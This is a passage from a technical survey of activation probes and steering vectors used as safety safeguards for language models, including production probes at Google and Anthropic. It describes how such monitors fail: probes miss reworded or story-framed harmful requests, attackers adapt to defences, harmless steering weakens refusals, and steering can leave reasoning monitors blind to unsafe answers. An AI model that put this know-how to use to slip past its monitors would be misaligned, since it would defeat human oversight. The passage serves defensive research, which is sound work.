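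The paper corrects an ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, which removes false positives but doesn't add back the harmful answers the judge missed. Suppose a judge flags 3% of answers as harmful, for an ASR of 3%, and people who reread samples find that 60% of the flagged answers and 2% of the rest are harmful. Multiplying by precision gives 1.8%, but the full estimate is 0.03 × 0.60 + 0.97 × 0.02 ≈ 3.7%. Developers should therefore have people check samples of both flagged and unflagged answers from the steered model.

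### The comparisons that a claim needs

A lower ASR than that of an unprotected model shows that a system does something. To show that the probe and the steering are each worth having, a test also needs these comparisons:

| Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| The same probe with a plain block | What steering adds to simply stopping the answer |
| The same steering, always on | What the gate saves on harmless requests, and what it misses on harmful ones |
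| A random direction of equal size, with the same gate | How much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all |
| A text classifier at the same false-positive rate | Whether reading hidden states improves detection |
| Rewriting the answer afterwards | Whether changing the answer during generation has any advantage |

A plain block is often hard to beat on safety. In the earlier example, it would reduce a₁ to zero and the harm rate from 4.9% to 3.0%, so steering would let through 19 more harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests. In return, the 990 people with harmless requests might get something useful instead of a fixed refusal. Whether that trade is good depends on the quality of their answers and the seriousness of the harm, so a study that reports only ASR doesn't give enough information to judge it.

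Random directions are a useful control because any large change to a hidden state can disrupt a harmful answer. Parekh and colleagues found that a random vector lowered the unsafe score nearly half as much as their own method did. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates hidden states instead of adding a vector, includes a random plane of rotation as a control for the same reason. A single random direction may be unusual, so averaging over several is better.

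Whether a probe or a text classifier performs better can depend on which types of harmful request the test includes. Fomin compared a probe with Llama Guard at similar false-positive rates, 3.7% for the probe and 3.0% for Llama Guard. The probe caught 64.7% of direct harmful requests and 59.5% of jailbreaks, while Llama Guard caught 97.4% and 28.9%.

The comparison should include rewriting because it is simple and needs no access to hidden states. The test should measure the extra time rewriting takes and how much harmful text reaches the user before the rewrite.

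### Unfamiliar prompts and informed attackers

If every harmful training prompt comes from one collection and every harmless one from another, a probe can pass a random-split test by recognising each collection's style. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B with one harmful and one harmless dataset. It classified 99.4% of held-out prompts from the same sources correctly, but caught only 7.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 15.2% of those in AdvBench. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data, with accuracy mostly above 95%. It takes minutes to train, so any study claiming that a probe detects harm should include it as a baseline.

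Wang, Wei and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The Llama probe still flagged about four fifths of the altered AdvBench prompts, but only 4% after GPT-4o reworded them. The probes seem to have learned to respond to how a request is phrased. They also responded to alarming words, since they flagged 40 to 80% of XSTest's harmless questions.

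More varied training data helps a probe generalize to unfamiliar datasets, but not enough to close the gap with familiar ones. Fomin used 18 datasets, training a probe on all but one and testing it on the one left out, for each dataset in turn. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 with this method. Recall at a threshold of 0.5 was 90.8% on AdvBench and 42.8% on HarmBench. This was much better than the probe with a single harmful training set, although the two studies also used different classifiers. Seven standard techniques for improving performance on unfamiliar data left the gap almost unchanged.

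If the detector's recall r fell from 0.95 to 0.428 and nothing else changed, the combined harm rate would rise from 4.9% to 35%. A better steering vector could not bring it below 34%, because the prompts the detector misses account for that much on their own.

Testing a probe on a dataset left out of its training measures how well it handles prompts written without knowledge of it. An attacker who knows about the defence can look for weak points and adjust after each failure. Fomin treats resistance to such attackers as a separate test, and cites work from 2025 in which attackers got past twelve recent defences by adapting to each one. In a fair test, attackers should therefore know how the system works, receive feedback and a stated number of attempts, and be free to target the probe, the steering or both.

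An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4.9% chance of success, an attacker with 20 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.951^20 ≈ 63%. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, so developers have to measure the success rate over repeated attempts directly. They should report the result for the most successful attack as well as the average, as *INSEP* does, because a defence that stops four attacks can still have a good average if it fails completely against a fifth, which an informed attacker would use.

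## When detecting a signal does not give control over the output

A probe can predict a behaviour from a feature of the hidden states that doesn't cause it. Thermometer readings predict how many people are wearing coats, but warming the thermometer won't make anyone take a coat off. Likewise, the hidden states may differ between refusals and harmful answers in a way that a probe can detect but that doesn't determine which one the model gives. For this reason, the weights of an accurate probe often don't work as a steering vector.

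### Why the best probe may steer badly

A probe may use some features only to cancel out noise. Suppose each hidden state had two numbers that both grow with prompt length, and harm added 1 to the first.

| Prompt | State | First number minus second |
|---|---|---|
| Short, harmless | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Long, harmless | (4, 4) | 0 |
| Short, harmful | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Long, harmful | (5, 4) | 1 |

The first number can't separate the two groups by itself, because it is 4 for the long harmless prompt and 1 for the short harmful one. Subtracting the second number removes the effect of length, so a probe with weights (1, −1) separates them perfectly. But the average harmful state is (3, 2) and the average harmless state is (2, 2), so the difference in means is (1, 0). Steering along the probe's weights would lower the second number as much as it raised the first, disturbing the model's representation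 of length for no benefit.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied a whole range of directions between these two:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)^−1 Δμ

Δμ is the difference in means, Σ describes how states vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. As λ increases from a small value to a very large one, w moves from a direction that corrects for this variation toward the plain difference in means. In the example, w is close to (1, −1) when λ is tiny, (2, −1) when λ equals the average variance of the two numbers, and (11, −1) when λ is ten times that.

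They tested these directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared steering at the same level of side effects, measured by how much it changed the models' predictions on unrelated sentences. Detection was best when λ was near the average variance, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that steered best was closer to the difference in means than the direction that detected best.

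Probe directions varied widely in how well they steered models compared with the difference in means. For truthfulness, a direction near the best probe shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference in means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means. Neither concept is harm, so it is unknown how much less effective a safety probe would be for steering.

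### Change the feature and look at the output

To find out whether a feature affects the output, developers have to change the feature. They add or remove its direction, let the model write, and compare the text with the unsteered answer and with text produced by adding or removing random directions of the same size. The probe's own score can't show whether steering worked, because adding αw to the activations, where w is the probe's weight vector and α is the steering strength, raises the probe's weighted sum by α‖w‖² whatever the model writes.

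Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) ran this test on two behaviours of Gemma 2 2B in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. The first was a habit of wrapping structured data in extra markers. A single direction identified the habit and, when added strongly enough, removed it from every answer. None of 100 random directions had any effect.

The second behaviour was inventing answers to questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of a made-up country. From layer 5 onwards, a probe perfectly separated 50 of these questions from 50 about real things. But adding the difference between the two groups' mean activations made the model invent more answers. A direction built from words that begin refusals worked better, and it lay about 83° from one of the directions used for detection.

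Developers can't use that angle to predict whether a probe can steer. The only reliable test is to steer with the probe's direction and read the answers. Two directions that each detected the invented names almost perfectly were about 83° apart, so a direction that detects well can be at almost any angle to the one that controls the behaviour. Even for the formatting habit, a detecting direction computed from hidden states was nearly at a right angle to the direction that steered the habit.

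A negative result takes more care to interpret than a positive one. If steering a feature doesn't change the output, the feature may have no effect, or the developers may have chosen the wrong layer, token or strength.

### Detecting factual errors without correcting them

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested steering on factual errors rather than harmful outputs. They asked seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, 500 questions from TriviaQA, and trained probes to predict which answers would be wrong. They then took the difference between the mean activations for right and wrong answers, within the compressed space the probe used, and added it at the probe's best layer before the first answer token. They tried three strengths in each direction. Steering corrected none of the wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model, strength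 and direction.

Detection was also modest, with AUROC between 0.58 and 0.73. A simpler detector, the probability the model assigned to its own answer, beat the probe on all five models with at least 410 million parameters. Unlike a probe, though, that detector needs the finished answer.

The zero correction rate is weaker evidence against steering than it appears. Correcting an answer requires the right fact, such as the name of a river or an actor, and a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones doesn't supply it. The correction rate also doesn't show whether steering changed the answers at all, because a different wrong answer, an unchanged one and an admission of ignorance would all count as failures. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the direction had no causal role or whether steering one layer at one position was the wrong intervention.

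Sadeghi and Becker counted "I don't know" answers separately, using 4,000 factual questions. They sorted each model's errors by how often it repeated the same wrong answer in five further attempts, then steered towards the average state for questions the model couldn't answer. The figures are percentage-point increases in "I don't know" answers.

| Original answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
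|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, repeated at most twice | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Wrong, repeated at least four times | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Steering made the models withhold many uncertain answers but few of the wrong answers they gave consistently, and it rarely supplied the right answer. On questions that the model had answered correctly in another attempt, steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of errors, while a random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. These groups contained only 33 to 71 questions, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The parallel with safety is only loose, but a good alternative answer requires new knowledge that a refusal, like "I don't know", does not.

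A probe can still help decide when to steer. When Sadeghi and Becker steered only the questions that their probe flagged, the loss of correct answers fell from 7 points to 2 on Llama and from 3 to 0.8 on Qwen. Llama kept 65% of the gain on shaky answers and Qwen kept 84%.

### Features that drive the answer and features that only predict it

A single probe can combine features that influence the output with features that don't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) separated the two for a truth probe in Gemma 2 9B. The model was instructed to deceive when judging factual statements as true or false. The probe distinguished true from false statements using the model's hidden states, with an AUROC of 0.98.

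One experiment used a sparse autoencoder to break each hidden state into features, then ranked all 16,384 features in two ways: by how closely a feature's direction matched the probe's, and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to small changes in the feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

To test a set of features S, they subtracted its contribution from the hidden state:

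h′ = h − Σ fᵢdᵢ, summed over the features in S

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i and dᵢ is its direction. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for 27%. Removing 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe changed the answer for 6%, and removing 16 random features changed it for 1%. The model still answered either "True" or "False" every time, so it had not simply broken down.

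The probe's score shifted by 24% when Tiwari and colleagues removed the probe-only features and by 5% when they removed the shared ones. A developer who judged the two interventions by this score would have preferred removing the probe-only features, even though that changed the answers less.

Removing the probe's whole direction still changed 18.1% of answers. But the features with the largest weights in a probe are not necessarily responsible for its effect, because a feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by its activation. A feature with a weight of 0.9 contributes nothing if it is never active, while one with a weight of 0.2 and an activation of 10 contributes 2. When Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 features using activation as well as weight, removing them changed 17.6% of answers, about three times as many as removing features selected by weight alone.

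In a sample of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False" and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the features controlled which word the model chose but not whether it told the truth. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap between the groups narrowed. The shared features changed 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features changed 8.5%. The researchers tested one layer of one model, so the exact proportions may differ in other layers or models.

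### Different layers for detecting and steering

The best layer for detecting a behaviour can differ from the best layer for steering it, as can the best direction. Bajwa and Poesio compared the same directions as detectors and as steering vectors for three behaviours in the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. They chose the detection layer by AUROC on the training data, and separately chose the five neighbouring layers where steering had the greatest effect.

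| Behaviour | Detection layer | Steering layers | Best detector on unfamiliar data | Strongest steering direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 | Logistic regression | Difference in means |
| Awareness of high stakes | 20 | 6–10 | Logistic regression | Difference in means |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 | Difference in means | Logistic regression with learned token weights |

Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, was best at detecting two of the behaviours but not the third, sycophancy. This was perhaps because the sycophantic and honest replies differed mainly in their last word, which suits a probe that reads only the last token. No single method of finding a direction was best in every case.

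Steering may work better at earlier layers because more of the network remains to process the change. Detection can benefit from later layers, where the model has had more layers to combine the parts of a complicated prompt. This would explain why the best layers for steering and detection coincided only for deception, the simplest of the three contrasts, but Bajwa and Poesio did not test this explanation.

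They measured steering in two ways. The first asks the model whether a transcript shows the behaviour, and records P(yes) − P(no) for transcripts without the behaviour, for transcripts with it, and for steered transcripts without it:

effect = (steered − without) / (with − without)

If the value were −0.1 with steering, −0.6 for transcripts without the behaviour and 0.4 for transcripts with it, the effect would be 0.5, or half the distance between the values for the two kinds of transcript. The second measure is a judge model's rating of the steered model's text.

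The two measures often gave different results. On real conversations, the strongest steering towards high stakes had an effect of 1.34 by the first measure, but the judge's rating of the generated text rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10. Steering changed how the model classified a conversation much more than it changed what the model wrote. A safeguard has to change what the model writes, so the first measure can't replace the second.

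Each rating averages only 24 answers, and Bajwa and Poesio did not compare the judge's ratings with human ratings. They also tested only whether steering could induce a behaviour. Most safeguards have to suppress a behaviour, and other layers or directions might work better for that.

Developers should therefore select and test the probe and the steering vector separately. They should choose the probe by its recall on unfamiliar prompts at an acceptable false-alarm rate. For the steering vector, they should start with the difference in means, compare the answers each candidate produces at the same level of side effects, and retune the strength for every layer they try. One direction can serve for both detection and steering only if it passes both tests. CAST uses separate vectors for its condition and its refusals, and SafeSwitch's refusal head doesn't use the probe's direction. AltSteer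 uses its refusal vector for both detection and steering.

Choosing the probe and steering layers separately can create a timing problem, because a probe at layer 20 gives its result too late to steer layers 6 to 10 in the same pass. The system must then process the prompt again, start steering at the next token, or use a probe at an earlier layer. An earlier probe may lose little accuracy. In the three models Sadeghi and Becker tested, detection at a layer slightly before the midpoint was within 0.004 AUROC of the best layer, averaged over the tested concepts.

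### Reasoning models: two places to look for harm

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before their final answer, and harmful content can appear in the reasoning, the answer or both. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models for this on about 41,000 prompts each. Two judge models scored the reasoning and the answer separately on 20 safety principles, from 1 for no concern to 5 for a severe violation. The reasoning or answer counted as unsafe if its average score on any principle was 4 or more.

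| Pattern | Reasoning | Answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Harmful | Harmful | The model considers ways to injure someone, then recommends some |
| Leak | Harmful | Safe | The model works through ways to poison food, then refuses |
| Escape | Safe | Harmful | The model plans items for a video game, then describes real weapons |

(A leak in this sense is unrelated to AltSteer's leakage rate.)

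The reasoning had a higher average severity than the answers in all 15 models, but the largest difference was only 0.028 points on the five-point scale because most outputs were harmless. For designing a safeguard, this difference matters less than where the harmful content appears. A check on the answer misses every leak, where only the reasoning is harmful, while a check on the reasoning misses every escape, where only the answer is harmful. Leaks are a problem if users can see the reasoning or a service stores it. SafeSwitch's compliance probe reads the third generated token, which in a reasoning model would usually be part of the reasoning and might reveal little about the answer.

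Li and colleagues also built a steering method, adaptive multi-principle steering, for models with accessible hidden states. For each principle k, it stores the average state of safe examples, s_k, and of unsafe ones, u_k. The steering vector v_k points from u_k to s_k and has length 1. A new state h activates the vector if it is closer to the unsafe average than to the safe one by more than a margin δ:

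g_k = ‖h − s_k‖ − ‖h − u_k‖

h′ = h + α Σ v_k, summed over principles with g_k > δ

If a state is 5 units from the safe average for privacy and 3 units from the unsafe average, g is 5 − 3 = 2. With a margin of 1, g exceeds the margin, so the system adds the privacy vector.

When δ is zero, this gate is a linear probe whose weights point along the difference in means, so the method uses the same direction to detect and to steer. Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that this direction is a reasonable choice for steering but a poor one for detection. Using a separately trained probe for each principle might therefore improve the gate without changing the steering vectors.

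The table gives the number of unsafe outputs before and after steering for two sets of about 2,000 prompts each. The familiar prompts came from the same sources as the examples used to compute the averages, and the new prompts came from other sources.

| Model | Prompts | Unsafe reasoning | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Familiar | 551 → 390 | 587 → 489 |
| | New | 336 → 158 | 425 → 342 |
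| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | Familiar | 354 → 197 | 360 → 203 |
| | New | 598 → 370 | 632 → 348 |
| MiMo 7B | Familiar | 237 → 54 | 212 → 161 |
| | New | 322 → 120 | 314 → 163 |

Steering reduced every count of unsafe reasoning and answers, and the 7B DeepSeek model kept 97.7% of its average accuracy on three general benchmarks. But for two of the models, the reasoning improved more than the answers. After steering, MiMo gave unsafe answers to 161 familiar prompts but wrote unsafe reasoning for only 54, so at least 107 of the unsafe answers followed reasoning that the judges considered safe. This kind of steering could make monitors less useful if they read only the reasoning.

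Li and colleagues tested the gate by comparing it with adding all 20 vectors to every prompt. On the 1.5B model, adaptive selection lowered the unsafe rate by 0.45, from 0.60 to 0.15, while adding every vector lowered it by only 0.05. On the 7B model, adaptive selection lowered the rate by 0.40 and adding every vector lowered it by 0.25.

The comparison changes both the choice of principles and the strength of the total push, because adding more vectors usually makes the push larger. If the vectors were at right angles, two at α = 2 would add up to a length of 2.8 and all 20 to 8.9. Too strong a push could itself explain the poor result, since raising α from 2 to 2.5 already lost part of the gain. Scaling both sums to the same length would isolate the benefit of choosing the right principles.

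The test was probably also very small, since all the published rates are multiples of 0.05, as they would be with 20 prompts. On the larger sets, unsafe answers from the 1.5B model fell by only 17 to 20%, much less than the fall from 0.60 to 0.15 would suggest.

The best settings were also unusual in that they changed the hidden state only once, during prefill, at the last layer. If the method alters that layer's output, the change can directly affect only the choice of the first token, because no later layer or token uses that state. The opening of the reasoning might matter enough to explain the result, but the result needs independent confirmation.

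Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that written reasoning can weaken simple refusal steering, though they tested only one 8-billion-parameter model. A vector that works on an ordinary chat model therefore needs retesting on a reasoning model, with steering applied while the model writes both its reasoning and its answer.

### When harmless steering weakens refusals

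Steering for a harmless purpose, such as a particular tone or output format, can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) found this in three models, using vectors built entirely from harmless data. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* examined vectors for ordinary behaviours in six models and found that some vectors weakened refusals while others strengthened them.

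The likely reason is overlap with the refusal direction. A vector of length 10 with a cosine similarity of −0.2 to that direction moves every state 2 units away from refusal, whatever its intended purpose. This similarity predicted a vector's effect on safety well in five of the six models, but had almost no relation to the effect in the smallest model.

A vector's name or training data therefore can't establish that it is safe. An operator can check for side effects as follows:

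- Run the same harmful prompts with the vector off and on, at every strength the service might use. Include known jailbreaks, because changes that look small on direct requests can be much larger on disguised ones.
- Run harmless prompts too, including ones with alarming words, to see whether the vector adds refusals.
- Measure the intended benefit in the same runs, so that a gain in format or tone appears next to any loss of safety.
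- Calculate the vector's similarity to the refusal direction at the layer where it acts. A strongly negative value is a warning, but a value near zero doesn't replace the other checks.
- Test the safety probe again with the vector on. Xiong and colleagues found that harmless-purpose steering moved the states of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones, which could cause a probe at a later layer to miss them.

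If a vector fails, the operator can try subtracting its component along the refusal direction, as AltSteer does with its alternative vector. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, this consistently reduced the effect on safety, but it may not remove it, because refusal depends on more than one direction. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) instead searches for a modified vector that restores safety, while limiting how much of the intended effect is lost and how many harmless requests the model newly refuses.

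Vectors for redirection need the same checks, because a gate applies them to the very prompts on which weaker refusals would matter most.

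## Running a probe and an intervention in a live service

Google and Anthropic have both built safety probes for their commercial models, and each published a detailed account in January 2026. Anthropic's system sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier and blocks those that fail this second check. Google's engineers write only that a service can run a "misuse mitigation" instead of continuing to generate. Neither account describes steering the model when a probe fires, so evidence about steering still comes from experiments.

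### Google's probes and very long inputs

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the prompt's hidden states at a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not the answer's. These requests are hard to detect because someone testing their own code may ask almost the same question as an attacker.

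Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, so a user can place a one-line harmful request among entire code repositories. Most of the probes were trained only on short prompts. A linear probe with mean pooling missed 99% of the attacks in long inputs because averaging over so many tokens diluted the signal from the request.

An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight:

score = Σ e^(a_j) s_j / Σ e^(a_j)

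s_j is the risk score of token j, and a_j sets its weight. Suppose ten harmful tokens have a = 5 and the rest have a = 0, so that each harmful token counts about 148 times as much as an ordinary one. The ten tokens carry 60% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but 0.15% in a million-token prompt. The attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks.

MultiMax, a design from the same team, replaces the weighted average with a maximum. It has several sets of weights, finds the highest-scoring token for each set, and adds up those scores. Like max pooling, this avoids dilution but causes more false alarms on long prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests is a compromise that computes a weighted average within each window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average.

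All figures below are percentages. The overall error gives false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks.

| Detector | Missed attacks, long inputs | False alarms, long ordinary inputs | Missed attacks, several turns | Missed attacks, rewritten as stories | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean pooling | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
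| MultiMax | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 | 44.8 | 5.35 |
| Selected probe | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 35.5 | 2.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 20.7 | 2.04 |

Training on long inputs also solved the length problem, but it took 22 times as much compute. Architecture mattered much more than the random starting point for training. Picking the best of 100 starting points typically lowered the overall error by 0.3 points, while switching from the mean-pooled linear probe to the best architecture lowered it by about 4. Google's AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite and test programs, tried about 2,500 designs and found one with an error of 2.53%.

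In Kramár and colleagues' results, a variant of their selected probe has an error of 2.50%, higher than Flash's, although they write in one passage that it outperforms all the language models. The selected probe also missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks and rewritten attacks as Flash. It did better on harmless security questions, wrongly flagging 6.7% of the short ones, compared with 14.1% for Flash.

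The rewritten attacks are weaker than those an attacker could make. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request as a story only once, without feedback from the detector, and the selected probe still missed 42% of them. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

The probe's main advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model check. Kramár and colleagues combined the probe with a language model, Flash, by setting two thresholds. The probe decides when its score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and Flash decides in between. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone. Another setting had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better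 established than the gain in accuracy.

The work informed probes for cyber misuse that Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. The error rates above come from test sets, so they don't show how often the deployed probes fire.

### Anthropic's probe and second check

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model being protected (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). Cunningham and colleagues describe a production system in which a linear probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the model writes, to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

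In tests on Claude Sonnet 4, a probe that read every layer at once missed about 1.4% of attacks in a set of some 7,000 exchanges, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. The all-layer probe almost matched a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier of that kind and combines their scores, measured before the sigmoid:

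z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

For example, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give a weighted sum of 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. This is below a threshold of zero, so the answer would continue. Combining the scores helps because the two detectors tend to make different mistakes.

Most of the reduction in compute comes from replacing the first-stage model with a probe. In an earlier two-stage version, the first stage was a language model about a third the size of the second, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. If compute is proportional to model size, that version used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything, with more than three quarters of it going to the first stage. The probe uses almost no extra compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to about 0.055. This matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and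 colleagues report. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) reports roughly 1% extra compute for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the company's first system.

The rate of false refusals is harder to establish. Anthropic ran a shadow deployment, which scores real traffic without acting on the result, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries, but defines it in the paper as the share of all queries that the system would refuse. Some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, so refusals of harmless queries would make up at most 0.05% of traffic.

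Anthropic also describes an 87% drop from the 0.38% it reported for its first system. The new paper's own version of that system had a rate of 0.073%, which would make the drop about a third. Two intermediate systems had lower rates than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The systems ran at different times and protected different models, so these rates are only roughly comparable.

Attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand. With only one case, the true rate could be as high as about 0.03 per thousand, so the result doesn't prove that the new system is more robust than the earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026 with the same main figures for computation and refusals.

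### Blocking, escalating or steering

In Anthropic's design, a flag from the probe only starts a second check. If the second check also raises a flag, the system blocks the rest of the response. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, as future work, feeding classifier signals directly into how the model picks its words. This would bring the system closer to steering, though it could also mean choosing among candidate tokens, as SafeSteer (decoding-level) does.

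Later in 2026, in a discussion of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic said its production models ship with safeguards that include cyber classifiers. A classifier can read text or hidden states and trigger any kind of response, so that statement is not evidence of steering either.

By Anthropic's figures, the probe would send 5,500 of 100,000 exchanges to the second check, which would flag about 50. Steering at the first alarm would therefore alter about 5,450 answers that the complete system would allow, so it would make sense only if it did almost no damage to harmless answers. Steering after the second check would alter only the 50, but there would be fewer false alarms whose effects redirection could soften, and a confirmed request for help with a weapon calls for a refusal anyway.

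Steering looks more promising for subjects where many of the requests still flagged after a second check are innocent. Cybersecurity is an obvious candidate. Someone asking how a past attack worked could get an explanation and defensive advice, but no usable attack code.

### The cost of reading and the cost of intervening

A probe on an 8-billion-parameter model takes almost no time to run. Khatri and colleagues report that their six-layer probe ran in under a millisecond, while generation typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds, though they don't specify the hardware. They count 12.6 million parameters in the probe. The layer sizes they list add up to about 13.9 million, but the difference hardly affects the running time.

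Each parameter requires about two arithmetic operations, one multiplication and one addition, so a check takes about 28 million operations. The model uses roughly 16 billion for one token, so checking every token would add less than 0.2% to the model's computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe reading 46 layers of 4,096 numbers takes only about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion.

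Khatri and colleagues treat the probe's delay as zero because it can run while the model generates:

total time = max(model time, probe time)

This holds for a monitor that can interrupt the answer later. If the gate has to decide before the first token, the model must wait, so the two times add up, but the user would hardly notice a millisecond. A second-stage classifier causes a longer delay. Khatri and colleagues cite measurements of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for various guard models.

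Intervening is more complicated because a service processes many requests together in a batch. The same probe can read every request, but only some need steering. For request i, the update becomes

h_i′ = h_i + g_i α_i v_i

where g_i is 1 if the gate has fired and 0 otherwise. In a batch of 64 requests, with hidden states of 4,096 numbers, this changes at most 262,144 numbers per steered layer at each step. The arithmetic is cheap, but the serving software has to keep track of a separate gate, strength and vector for each request. AltSteer also needs to know how far each answer has progressed.

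Other interventions need more resources. SafeSwitch's refusal head is a second output matrix with about half a billion parameters, or about a gigabyte at two bytes per parameter. A batch containing both flagged and unflagged requests needs both matrices. Adding a vector during prefill causes a different problem if the service stores the processed start of a prompt, such as a long system message, for reuse. The service must not reuse the steered version for an unflagged request.

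Blocking uses the least compute of any intervention because it stops generation and frees capacity for other users, whereas a steered answer continues to its full length. These are estimates from arithmetic, so an operator would have to measure speed with realistic batches, including the occasional one in which many gates fire at once.

Probing and steering a model require access to its hidden states. The model's developer has this access, and so does a company that hosts an open model. A business that uses a closed model through an ordinary interface usually doesn't, so it has to check the text or rely on the provider's safeguards. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can also remove the probe.

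### Thresholds, released text and logs

In a two-stage system, the probe's threshold should be low because the second check can correct false alarms but doesn't run on exchanges the probe misses. If the probe catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second check confirms 95% of those, the system catches about 93%. Improving only the second check could raise this to at most 98%.

The final threshold depends on the costs of the two kinds of error. Let c_f be the cost of a false alarm and c_m the cost of a missed harmful answer. If p is an accurate probability for live traffic and the intervention always works, the service should intervene when

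p > c_f / (c_f + c_m)

For a weapons request, a miss might be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so the service would intervene when the probability of harm reaches 1%. For petty theft, a miss might be four times as bad, which gives a threshold of 20%. If redirection made a false alarm half as bad, the theft threshold would fall to 11%. The probabilities must reflect how rare harmful requests are in the service.

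An operator who sets a separate threshold for each type of harm also needs test results for each type. Google's tests cover cyberattacks, and Anthropic's cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so neither set of figures would help an operator choose a threshold for self-harm or fraud.

A two-stage service can release text normally until the probe fires, then hold back the rest while the classifier decides. At Anthropic's escalation rate, only about one exchange in 18 would be delayed. A chat application can also remove text from the screen, but the user may have copied it, and software that received it through an API will keep it. The service should also delete a blocked partial answer from the conversation history so the model doesn't continue from it in the next turn.

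Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier fired at any point in the answer, even if harmful details came before it fired. They note that this may underestimate the attack success rate. Developers should therefore grade the text the user received before the classifier fired.

Useful log entries include the probe's score, the threshold, the versions of the model and probe, the second verdict and the action taken. Reviewers also need a random sample of exchanges that raised no alarm. Storing the hidden states is rarely practical. At two bytes per number, the states from a 1,000-token exchange in a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per state would take up about 262 megabytes.

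Operators can also use logs to detect when a safeguard has stopped working. During testing, Cunningham and colleagues found that faults in the surrounding software could act as effective jailbreaks. If the probe normally escalates 5.5% of traffic and the rate suddenly falls to zero, the likely cause is a fault rather than a change in what users want.

### When the model changes

A probe learns where harmful requests are represented in one model's hidden states, and updating the model can shift those representations. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then applied them to modified versions of both models.

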